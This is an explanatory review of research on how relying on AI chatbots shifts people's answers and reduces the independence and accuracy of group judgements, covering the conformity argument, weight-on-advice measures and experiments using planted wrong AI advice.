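# How AI assistance affects independent judgement and group deliberation

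## The conformity argument and how reliance is measured

People now ask chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, questions that they used to answer alone or take to a colleague. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. Most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance, and 30% related to paid work. Researchers who study AI assistance want to know how seeing a model's answer affects people's own answers, and how that then affects the committees and crowds those people form.

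Most tools for measuring reliance on AI come from older research on advice. Psychologists spent decades measuring how much people take one another's advice, and when software began to give recommendations, researchers in human-computer interaction replaced the human adviser with a program. They found that people in some settings trusted an algorithm less than its track record justified, a pattern called algorithm aversion, while people in other settings trusted it too much. A chatbot differs from a forecasting program because it can explain its advice and answer objections, and because millions of people consult the same one. Such wide use of a single adviser has raised a concern about groups.

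### The argument in five steps

Put as an argument, the worry runs as follows.

1. People consult AI models when they form judgements.
2. Their answers move toward the model's output, even when that output is wrong.
3. Different people receive similar output, because they use the same model or models that resemble one another.
4. Their errors therefore become correlated: they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.
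5. Groups made up of such people lose accuracy and dissent.

This is the conformity argument, reconstructed from claims that several authors make separately. The reconstruction includes links between those claims that some of the authors leave unstated.

The closest published version is Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which is about forecasting and calls the danger "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. Spiro sets three conditions for harm: models have systematic biases, different companies' models share those biases, and people absorb them. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue much more broadly that reliance on the same few models narrows how people write, what perspectives they take and how they reason, and that this harms collective intelligence.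 Much of what they discuss, such as prose style, has no right answer, so the term "errors" does not fit it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a third version, which concerns standards of justification. In this version, once enough individuals stop checking their beliefs against evidence, public knowledge as a whole becomes less well justified, and the lower standard then spreads back to individuals. A society could suffer that loss for some time and still hold mostly true beliefs.

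The five steps follow Spiro's version closely because errors on questions with known answers are the easiest to measure. They also include dissent, which he does not list among his conditions.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. People might consult models constantly but overrule them whenever the models are wrong. They might defer to the models but receive different output because they worded their questions differently or supplied different background. People can also give similar answers without sharing errors, as when two people copy the same correct answer. And a group whose errors have become correlated may still do better than before if each member has become accurate enough to compensate.

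A group can also be accurate but have no dissenters. This happens when everybody agrees with a model that is nearly always right, and it leaves nobody in a position to notice when the model is wrong.

### Why independent errors matter

A group can be more accurate than its members because their mistakes partly cancel. If one person guesses too high and another too low, the average is closer to the truth. This is usually called the wisdom of crowds, and the standard example is Francis Galton's report that the median of several hundred separate guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. Mistakes cancel only when guesses fall on both sides of the truth. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* calls this "bracketing" and explains that it becomes rare when judgements are heavily correlated, because they tend to fall on the same side.

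The corresponding result for votes is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. *When the crowd gets it wrong* lists its assumptions: voters are about equally competent, they decide independently, and a simple majority decides the outcome. Under these assumptions, if each voter is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three independent voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the other 100 voters all copy one member, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

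Real groups lie between these extremes, and a simple formula shows where. Suppose N people estimate a quantity, their random errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared size of an error), and the average correlation between two people's errors is r. The error of the group's average then has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. An average of n fully independent people would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judgements:

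**effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)**

With 100 people and r = 0, the effective number is 100. At r = 0.2 it is about 4.8, and at r = 0.77 about 1.3.

| Average error correlation r | 3 people | 100 people | Limit for a very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1/r, the upper limit however many people are recruited. Correlation can do little harm to a small committee, because it has few judgements to average, but a large crowd loses most of the benefit of its size even when r is fairly low.

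The lower value of r is based on the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for the errors of human forecasters. The higher value, 0.77, is the average correlation he measured between the errors of three companies' models. People who consult models would come near it only if they copied the output almost entirely.

The idea is older than AI. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work to panels of models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries the information of fewer independent ones, and found the upper limits "remarkably low".

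Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number summarises a loss of independent information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. The majority vote of a few excellent judges with shared errors can be right more often than that of many poor judges with separate errors. The formula also covers only random error. If everyone overestimates by ten on average, the average of a million estimates is still ten too high. For this reason, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* lists lack of bias, alongside uncorrelated errors, as an assumption behind the wisdom of crowds. It also notes that earlier studies disagree on whether letting people see each other's estimates helps or harms the group.

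An identity often called the diversity prediction theorem shows how both results are possible. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 55 and two people guess 40 and 60. Their average squared error is 125, the variance is 100, and the group's squared error is 25. Now both consult a model and copy its answer. If the model gives 54, the variance falls to zero and the group's squared error falls to 1. If it gives 45, the variance also falls to zero and the members become more accurate on average, with their average squared error falling from 125 to 100, but the group's squared error rises from 25 to 100. Showing that assistants reduce the variety of answers therefore does not establish that groups lose accuracy, because that also depends on how accurate the shared answer is.

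### Weight on advice

To see whether a person's answer moves, experimenters need to know where it started. In an answer-first design, which researchers call a judge-advisor system, the participant gives an answer, sees advice, and answers again. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

**weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

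If a person first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight they gave the advice is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

The fraction is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and *Belief Revision and Delusions* had to drop about 2% of answers for this reason. Occasionally a final estimate overshoots the advice, which gives a weight above 1; *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows a common practice and resets such values to 1. The fraction also can't be calculated when people see the model's answer before forming their own, because there is no first estimate.

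*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational benchmark, so on their reading people usually take too little advice. But 50% is the right weight only when the adviser is about as accurate as the person. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of the person's and unrelated to it, the weight that minimises expected squared error is 80%. Giving a good model's output a high weight is therefore not in itself a sign of a problem.

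Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean weight of 0.3 on advice could come from a person who always moves 30% of the way toward it, or from one who ignores it on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the rest. The two habits have nearly the same effect on a crowd that averages its members' numbers, but they differ when the group needs somebody to object. If 30 people in 100 copy the model and 70 ignore it, the group still has 70 potential dissenters, but if all 100 move partway toward it, there may be nobody who still holds their original view firmly.

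Weight on advice also links individual behaviour to the effective number. Suppose 100 people whose errors are independent all get the same advice from a model that is exactly as accurate as each of them, and each puts a weight of 0.3 on it. Each person's expected squared error falls by 42%, because averaging in a second opinion removes some noise. But every answer now contains part of the model's error, so the correlation between people's errors rises from 0 to about 0.16, and the expected squared error of the crowd's average becomes more than nine times what it was.

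This is a simple case of the conformity argument, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the people began fully independent. If their errors instead start with a correlation of 0.2, and the model's error is unrelated to theirs, the same advice raises the correlation to about 0.32 and cuts the effective number from 4.8 to 3. But the crowd's expected squared error falls by about 8%, because the model adds an outside view that a somewhat uniform crowd lacked. This gain disappears if the model's error overlaps even a little with the error that the people already share, and Spiro suspects a large overlap because models learn from what people write.

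### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Many questions, such as whether a claim is true or false, have no midpoint, so a person who sees contrary advice either switches or stays. It then matters whether the person or the advice was right. A yes-or-no question therefore allows four combinations, because the person can switch or stay in either case.

| Person's first answer | Model's advice | If the person stays | If the person switches |
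|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Justified self-reliance | **Over-reliance** |
| Wrong | Right | **Under-reliance** | Justified reliance on the model |
| Right | Right | Right, but reliance is invisible | Not prompted by the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, but reliance is invisible | Not prompted by the advice |

Over-reliance is adopting a model's wrong answer when one's own judgement was, or would have been, right. Under-reliance is rejecting a model's right answer in favour of one's own wrong one. In the bottom two rows, the person and the model agree from the start, so the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the model, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states explicitly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the same limit into its definition of the level of reliance, which is the probability that a decision-maker chooses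 the model's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one.

Published rates of over-reliance do not all use the same denominator, and this can make a large difference. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question on which the model is wrong. Sixty are right at first, and 15 of those switch to the model's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts over-reliance only among people who were right at first, which gives 15 out of 60, or 25%. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) defines it more widely, as "users accepting incorrect LLM recommendations". Read broadly, that definition also includes the 40 people who were wrong from the start and end up with the model's answer, which gives 55 out of 100, or 55%.

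Because the definition says "would have been", it also covers experiments in which participants give no answer before seeing the advice. Researchers then have to compare them with other people who received no advice. If 60% of an unaided group get a question right and only 45% of a group shown wrong advice do, the advice lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, though nobody can tell which individuals it misled. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses the same counterfactual standard, sorting cases by whether the advice is better or worse than what the person would have reached alone. Its example of under-reliance is a doctor who rejects a correct AI diagnosis.

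### Why people move

People may switch to someone else's answer for different reasons. Psychologists call it informational influence when people treat the other answer as evidence of what is true, and normative influence when they want to gain approval or avoid standing out. In Solomon Asch's line experiments, some participants repeated a plainly wrong answer that everyone else in the room had given. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) apply the distinction to AI advisers and report mixed earlier evidence on whether machines exert either kind of influence. Machines seem to exert less normative pressure than people do, though the pressure can grow when a machine looks or behaves more like a person.

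People may conform to avoid discomfort or because they take a model's answer as good evidence. *A normative theory of luck* describes both as making people's expressed beliefs more alike, but they have different remedies in groups. A secret ballot may recover the view of someone who goes along only to avoid discomfort, since they still privately hold it. Someone who took the model's answer as good evidence has changed their mind and will give that answer even in a secret ballot.

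Informational influence may be entirely reasonable. If a source about as accurate as I am gives an estimate of 60 where I said 40, I should move toward 60. Anchoring is a pull toward a value seen before judging, beyond what the information in that value justifies. It is clearest when the value carries no information, as when people know that 60 was drawn at random and their estimates still move toward it. A model's estimate carries some information, so the movement it causes will often mix reasonable updating with anchoring, and an experimenter needs a benchmark to separate them. One benchmark is the weight that the model's accuracy would justify. For forecasts that changed over time, Spiro instead separates movement toward what later turned out to be true, which he treats as rational updating, from any further movement toward what the models predicted.

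### Why experimenters plant wrong advice

Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, and one user checks every answer while another checks none. Both users score well on those 95 questions, and their results differ only on the five the model gets wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the same point that a person who merely complies with an accurate system will perform well without showing whether they can tell good advice from bad.

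Natural errors are slow to collect and tend to occur on obscure questions that the unaided person would also have got wrong. So experimenters write the wrong answers themselves or instruct the model to argue for them. They can then put the error on a question that most people answer correctly alone, and show the same error to everyone. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* used planted misinformation that imitated real model failures, such as invented facts and outdated information. Jones and colleagues gave some participants an adviser that was wrong every time.

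The drawback of this control is that an adviser that is wrong half the time does not closely resemble the models people use. Nor does a rate of over-reliance estimate how often people go wrong in ordinary use. Suppose people see a wrong answer from the model on 5% of the questions they would have answered correctly alone, and adopt 40% of those wrong answers. The model then misleads them on 2% of such questions. The conformity argument depends on the 40% figure, because it concerns how people respond to an error they share, but the 2% figure matters for estimating how much damage to expect.

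Accepting a planted error shows that no effective check took place, but it doesn't prove that the person was foolish. If the adviser has been reliable and checking takes a lot of effort, skipping the check may be reasonable even when it leads to a mistake. Experimenters also need trials on which the advice is right, because a participant who rejects everything the model offers will show no over-reliance but will also reject every correct answer.

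## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

The second step of the conformity argument is that people's answers move toward a model's output even when that output is wrong. Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. Their January 2026 preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny.

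### The puzzles and the hidden prompts

Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check the first answer that occurs to them. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little more thought. In the classic example, which the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge gives in its account of the experiments, a bat and a ball together cost £1.10, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The right answer is 5p. The tempting answer is 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20.

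Many people already know the bat-and-ball puzzle, so Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles. *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady*, a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, illustrates the type with an updated version of another old puzzle: if five AIs write five programs in five minutes, how long do a hundred AIs need to write a hundred programs? The correct answer is five minutes, though 100 is tempting.

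Participants with access to AI had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. They could ignore it or ask it about anything. Hidden instructions controlled only its reply about the puzzle on the screen. That reply gave, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation and no sign of doubt. About half of these replies were wrong, and participants did not know this. Because the instructions caused the mistakes, the results do not show how often GPT-4o gets such puzzles wrong on its own.

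Shaw considers the optional chat essential. He told the news site PsyPost that showing people a ready-made "AI-generated answer" differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant (Dolan, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, 2026). This choice makes the experiment more realistic, but the people who consult the assistant may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly can mislead.

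### What the wrong answers cost

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 359 people to work alone (121) or with the chatbot available (238). Those with access opened the chat on about 54% of their puzzle attempts. When they did, they followed the chatbot's reply 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong.

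The 79.8% covers only trials on which people chose to ask the chatbot, and it includes mistakes they would have made anyway. Many people make the planted error unaided, and someone who had already thought of 10p had no reason to change their answer after reading 10p in the chat. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it excludes those mistakes.

Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough estimate, which they do not make themselves, of how often people who submitted the chatbot's wrong answer would have been right alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all trials, including the 47% on which people never opened the chat. If the chat affected only the people who opened it, accuracy on the other 53% of trials must have dropped by about 27 points. For every 100 times that people asked and received a wrong answer, they submitted it about 80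 times. In about 27 of those 80 cases they would have been right alone, and in the other 53 or so they would probably have been wrong anyway.

The same numbers give an estimate of over-reliance in the narrow sense, which counts only people who would have been right without the advice. People rejected about 20 of those 100 wrong replies, so they can have given at most 20 right answers. Without the advice, they would have given 27 more, or at most 47. They therefore lost 27 out of 47, or nearly 60%. This is well below 80%, but wrong advice still spoiled more than half of the answers people would have got right alone.

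The estimate is valid only if the chat had no effect on people who left it closed. Shaw and Nave's second experiment offers some support for this, because participants who opened the chat at most once scored about as well as people did without it.

The chatbot gave the wrong answer that was most likely to feel right. People would probably have rejected an arbitrary one, such as a ball costing 37p, more often. Outside the laboratory, some errors are harder to catch than these because the user has no quick way to check them. A rate measured on these puzzles may therefore not hold for legal or medical questions.

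### A time limit

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people access to the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles and used the remaining one, placed at random, as an unaided baseline. They gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest no time limit.

People did not consult the chatbot more often under the time limit, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. They opened the chat on 49.9% of trials with the limit and 53.9% without. The limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and by a similar amount, from 51.9% to 38.9%, when it was available.

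Shaw and Nave emphasise that a correct chatbot made up for the lack of time. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those with a time limit got 71.3% right when the chatbot was right, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with unlimited time. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 12.1% right. But these people chose to use the chatbot, so part of the difference may reflect who they were.

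With a 30-second limit, people followed the chatbot's right answers less often (67.4% of the time, against 80.3% without the limit), while the rate for wrong answers hardly changed (72.3% against 74.6%). The difference between those two changes was not statistically significant. Part of the drop for right answers may also be due to participants running out of time, since they had to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer within the limit. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, even if the participant was still reading a correct reply and had not rejected it.

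### Pay and feedback

The third experiment tested whether people would check more carefully if they had a reason to. Shaw and Nave gave 238 of the 450 participants $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

People with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% against 87.6%. This suggests they had become better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, not just more suspicious of it. Because Shaw and Nave combined pay and feedback, their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Feedback alone could have helped, since it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes and that the puzzles were trickier than they looked.

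With pay and feedback, people rejected more of the chatbot's bad advice, and their accuracy when it was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. But their unaided accuracy also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 11.7 points without pay and feedback, and by 18.7 points with them. The unaided figures come from one puzzle per person, so the increase from 11.7 to 18.7 points may be chance, but there is no sign that the loss shrank.

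### How accurate the assistant has to be

Whether access to such a chatbot helps on average depends on how often it is right. Suppose it is right on a share p of the puzzles. With the accuracies from the first experiment, people with access would average 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) per cent. This equals the unaided 45.8% when

**p = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36**

On these figures, access raises average accuracy if the assistant is right more than about 36% of the time. This break-even point follows from Shaw and Nave's results, though they do not calculate it themselves. The same formula works for the third experiment.

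| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

If people copied every answer they asked for, the break-even point would equal their unaided accuracy. It is about ten points lower in each row because people rejected more wrong answers than right ones, so checking had some value even in the first experiment. The table also shows why better reasoners need a more accurate assistant. They would solve more of the puzzles unaided, so its mistakes harm them more and its help benefits them less.

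The calculation assumes that people would open the chat and follow its answers at the same rates however reliable it was, but people who kept seeing the assistant fail would probably stop asking. It also assumes that the assistant's errors are of the same tempting kind and spread evenly over the puzzles. Sampling error alone could move the 36% figure by about ten points in either direction. An average also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which may not be true outside a puzzle test.

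Real assistants are usually well above the break-even point on questions like these. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives an average accuracy of 69%. Anyone who copied its answer to every puzzle would get 95% right, so the people in the first experiment would lose far more accuracy by leaving the chat closed than by trusting the assistant too much.

The people who left the chat closed also matter for groups, because they could dissent when the chatbot misleads others. Shaw and Nave set the chatbot to be right or wrong separately for each participant and puzzle, so participants did not all get the same error. If they had, nearly half would not have seen it because they left the chat closed.

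### Who follows wrong answers

After the puzzles, participants filled in short questionnaires on their trust in AI and their "need for cognition", psychologists' term for enjoying effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues measured the same trait with statements such as "I would rather do something that requires little thought". Agreeing with this statement indicates a low need for cognition. Shaw and Nave's participants also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

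Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of whether people followed the chatbot. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation above average in trust opened the chat more often, and those who opened it had about 3.5 times the usual odds of following a wrong answer. People equally far above average in fluid intelligence had less than a quarter of the usual odds of doing so. People who enjoyed thinking were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable difference in how often they followed it after asking. They seem to have avoided its mistakes largely by asking less often.

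The second experiment confirmed only the result for trust. Fluid intelligence and enjoyment of thinking did not predict whether people followed the answers they had asked for. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, all three traits predicted this in the expected directions.

None of this shows that trust causes over-reliance. Participants rated their trust after using the chatbot, so their experience with it could have changed the rating. People with high fluid intelligence solve more of these puzzles alone, so they can more easily recognise a wrong reply.

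### Surrender or ordinary delegation

Shaw and Nave accept that people often delegate thinking to tools without harm. They contrast cognitive surrender with cognitive offloading, an older term for handing a limited part of a task to a tool, such as using a calculator for the arithmetic in a larger problem. A person who offloads still decides how to approach the problem and judges the result, whereas a person who surrenders lets the tool's answer replace their own judgement. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why students might learn less with generative AI when they did not with calculators and search engines, which left the reasoning to them.

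The distinction between surrender and offloading is clear enough in theory, but the experiments don't measure it well. On trials where people opened the chat and received a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted following that answer as surrender (73.2% of such trials across the three experiments) and rejecting it in favour of the right answer as offloading (19.7%). On the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but were still wrong.

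If someone works out 10p alone, asks the chatbot to confirm it, gets 10p back and submits it, Shaw and Nave would classify this as surrender, although the person constructed the answer first. Someone who dismisses the reply and solves the puzzle unaided would count as offloading, although they delegated nothing. The classification also leaves out anyone who received a right answer and checked it before using it, which is the best example of sensible delegation. To separate these cases, researchers would need to observe people's reasoning, or at least have them commit to an answer before seeing the chatbot's.

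In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says the two main signs of surrender are that people do worse than they would have without AI and that they become more confident. Doing worse when the advice is wrong is weak evidence of surrender, because it happens whenever people rely on the chatbot without checking every answer, even if that reliance is reasonable. In the first experiment, people who copied the chatbot on every puzzle would have got about 50% right, slightly more than the 45.8% that people got alone. Nave says in the same call that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

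Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In the first experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at 65.3 out of 100 on average, and people with access at 77.0. Some increase was reasonable, because access also raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%, but confidence rose by more than twice as many points. Getting more wrong replies did not significantly lower people's confidence. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes separate research in which people who used ChatGPT on logical reasoning problems also overestimated how well they had done.

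Shaw's best argument that participants did more than delegate is that the answers were so easy to check. As he says in the call, they needed only "that little bit of verification" to discover the error. Confirming that a 10p ball doesn't work takes one addition, so skipping it saved little effort. But people working alone also got more than half the puzzles wrong, presumably often because they didn't check their own first idea. The chatbot added to this problem by making some people skip a check they would otherwise have made.

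It is also unclear how much of this is specific to AI. Shaw and Nave did not include a group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a printed answer sheet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike features of the chatbot caused the behaviour.

Interviews can reveal reasoning that counts of answers leave out. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) collected accounts from software engineering students who felt they had given up judging what AI was doing in their work. Standard survey questions with fixed answers missed this, and it emerged only when students described their experience in their own words. Some had found ways to regain control, such as making the AI work in small steps that they could test. These accounts support the idea that people do experience this surrender of judgement, but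 they can't establish how common it is or how many errors it causes.

### The theory and its critics

Shaw and Nave present their results as evidence for Tri-System Theory. It extends the account of the mind popularised by Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in which System 1 produces quick intuitions and System 2 does slow, effortful reasoning. They add AI as System 3, a source of reasoning outside the brain that can support the other two or take their place. In surrender, a person accepts System 3's answer after at most a brief intuition, without using System 2.

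The results are compatible with this theory, but they don't favour it over simpler ones. Any theory in which people often take advice without checking it predicts higher accuracy with right answers and lower accuracy with wrong ones. The two-system account behind Tri-System Theory is also disputed. Wim De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, objects to the assumption that certain answers can come only from deliberation. If some people reach 5p by intuition, a right answer doesn't prove that they deliberated. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, go further and call the flaws of dual-process theories fatal. Both criticisms predate Tri-System Theory, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the two-system distinction is simplistic. The measured changes in accuracy don't depend on whether the three systems describe the mind well.

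Other researchers have quickly taken up the work, as in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), but no independent group appears to have published a direct replication. The closest substitutes are later experiments in the original paper, where participants followed wrong answers 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 80.0% without pay or feedback, close to the original 79.8%. All of these figures come from the same seven puzzles, and each person took part only once, so they don't show whether people would learn to catch the errors after weeks of using the same assistant.

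## Questions that people were free to leave unanswered

Shaw and Nave scored every puzzle as right or wrong. Outside a test, people can also say "I don't know", and a group benefits when its less informed members do so, because they then add no errors to its judgement. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro call this choice judgement suspension. Their paper *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, released in July 2026, uses five experiments with 3,132 participants to measure how access to AI changes this choice. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed when Capraro discussed it in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*.

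### Six film questions and a bad adviser

All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, including the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers picked details so minor that online texts would rarely mention them, because a language model trained on those texts tends to invent answers about such details.

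The adviser was Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants never saw the model's name. One question was which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in the Asterix films. In different replies, the model named a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, each with a confident sentence of explanation, but the right answer is a sea monster or a griffin.

Participants typed their answers freely, and two authors sorted them by hand. Blank boxes, random typing and statements such as "I'm not sure" counted as suspending judgement. A hesitant guess like "green?" counted as an answer.

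The marking was generous. "A car" earned credit for Monica's vehicle and "green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle, so some of the right answers that people gave without AI were probably lucky guesses. Two of the 18 model replies that the researchers stored for the later experiments also contain an accepted colour, so someone who copied only the colour from every reply could expect to be right about 11% of the time.

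### How often people declined

In Study 1a, 314 people either worked alone or could send any question to the model. Those working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with access to AI declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so for Study 1b Marcoccia and colleagues replaced it with stored replies and showed one of three at random to anyone who asked. Among the 310 participants in Study 1b, those without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%.

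Study 2, with 812 participants, added a confidence rating after every question. Among people whose answers did not affect their pay, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 28% to 10%. Part of the confidence gap arises because people without AI declined to answer more often and presumably gave those responses low ratings. But even if they rated every declined question at zero, their average confidence on the questions they answered would be only about 36.

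Fewer people declined to answer in Study 2 than in the earlier experiments (17% without AI and 1% with it), perhaps because asking people to rate their confidence in an answer encourages them to give one. With AI, wrong answers rose from 55% of all questions to 89%. About half of that rise replaced an "I don't know", and the other half replaced answers that people would have got right without AI, whether by knowing or by guessing.

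### Ten cents for a right answer, ten cents off for a wrong one

In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. Under this rule, answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Study 3, with 843 participants, dropped the confidence ratings and repeated the payment rule next to every question, in case people in Study 2 had forgotten it. Study 4, with 853 participants, kept those changes and displayed the AI's reply automatically.

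| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI | Requests for advice (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% | 5.4 |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% | 4.9 |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% | 5.3 |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 4.5 |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% | shown to all |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% | shown to all |

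Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. In Study 2, money made no significant difference to how often people declined, with or without AI. In Study 3, it raised the rate by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. In Study 4, it raised the rate by about 5 points without AI, which could be due to chance, and by about 6 with it. None of the three experiments showed that AI weakened the effect. The researchers conclude that AI and money acted largely independently, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The Study 3 data are also consistent with AI removing more than half of the effect.

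Payment raised the accuracy of people who had AI by 5 to 7 points in each experiment. In Studies 3 and 4 it did not improve the accuracy of people without AI, who could not learn film details by trying harder. People with AI could benefit from being cautious, because they could go back to their own answer. When paid, they also asked for advice less often in Studies 2 and 3. That can't explain the improvement in Study 4, where nobody could avoid the advice, so some people there must have read the AI's reply and overruled it. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment had combined payment with feedback, which left open whether payment alone would help. In these experiments only the payment rule and its reminders differed, and payment helped a little.

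The effect was small compared with what people gave up. Under the payment rule, the average participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. The base fee for the task was 30 pence, and declining all six questions would have cost nothing.

### Advice that nobody asked for

Of the five studies, Study 4 most closely resembles the way many people now encounter AI answers. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, appear even to users who would never open a chatbot. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that they reach more than 2 billion users.

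Requiring people to ask for advice did little to preserve their willingness to leave questions unanswered. When the reply appeared without their asking and no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%, much as it had in Study 3. One reason is that most people in Study 3 had asked anyway, on more than five of the six questions, so showing the reply to everyone meant few additional people saw it.

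*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) studied unsolicited advice in a more natural setting. The researchers gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and a working search engine. Some saw only ordinary links. Others also saw an AI overview, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. A third group saw the overview and also had a chatbot that coached them in checking sources without answering the question. The coaching did not significantly improve their answers. The researchers attributed this largely to people chatting instead of exploring the search results, and to a bias toward positive information.

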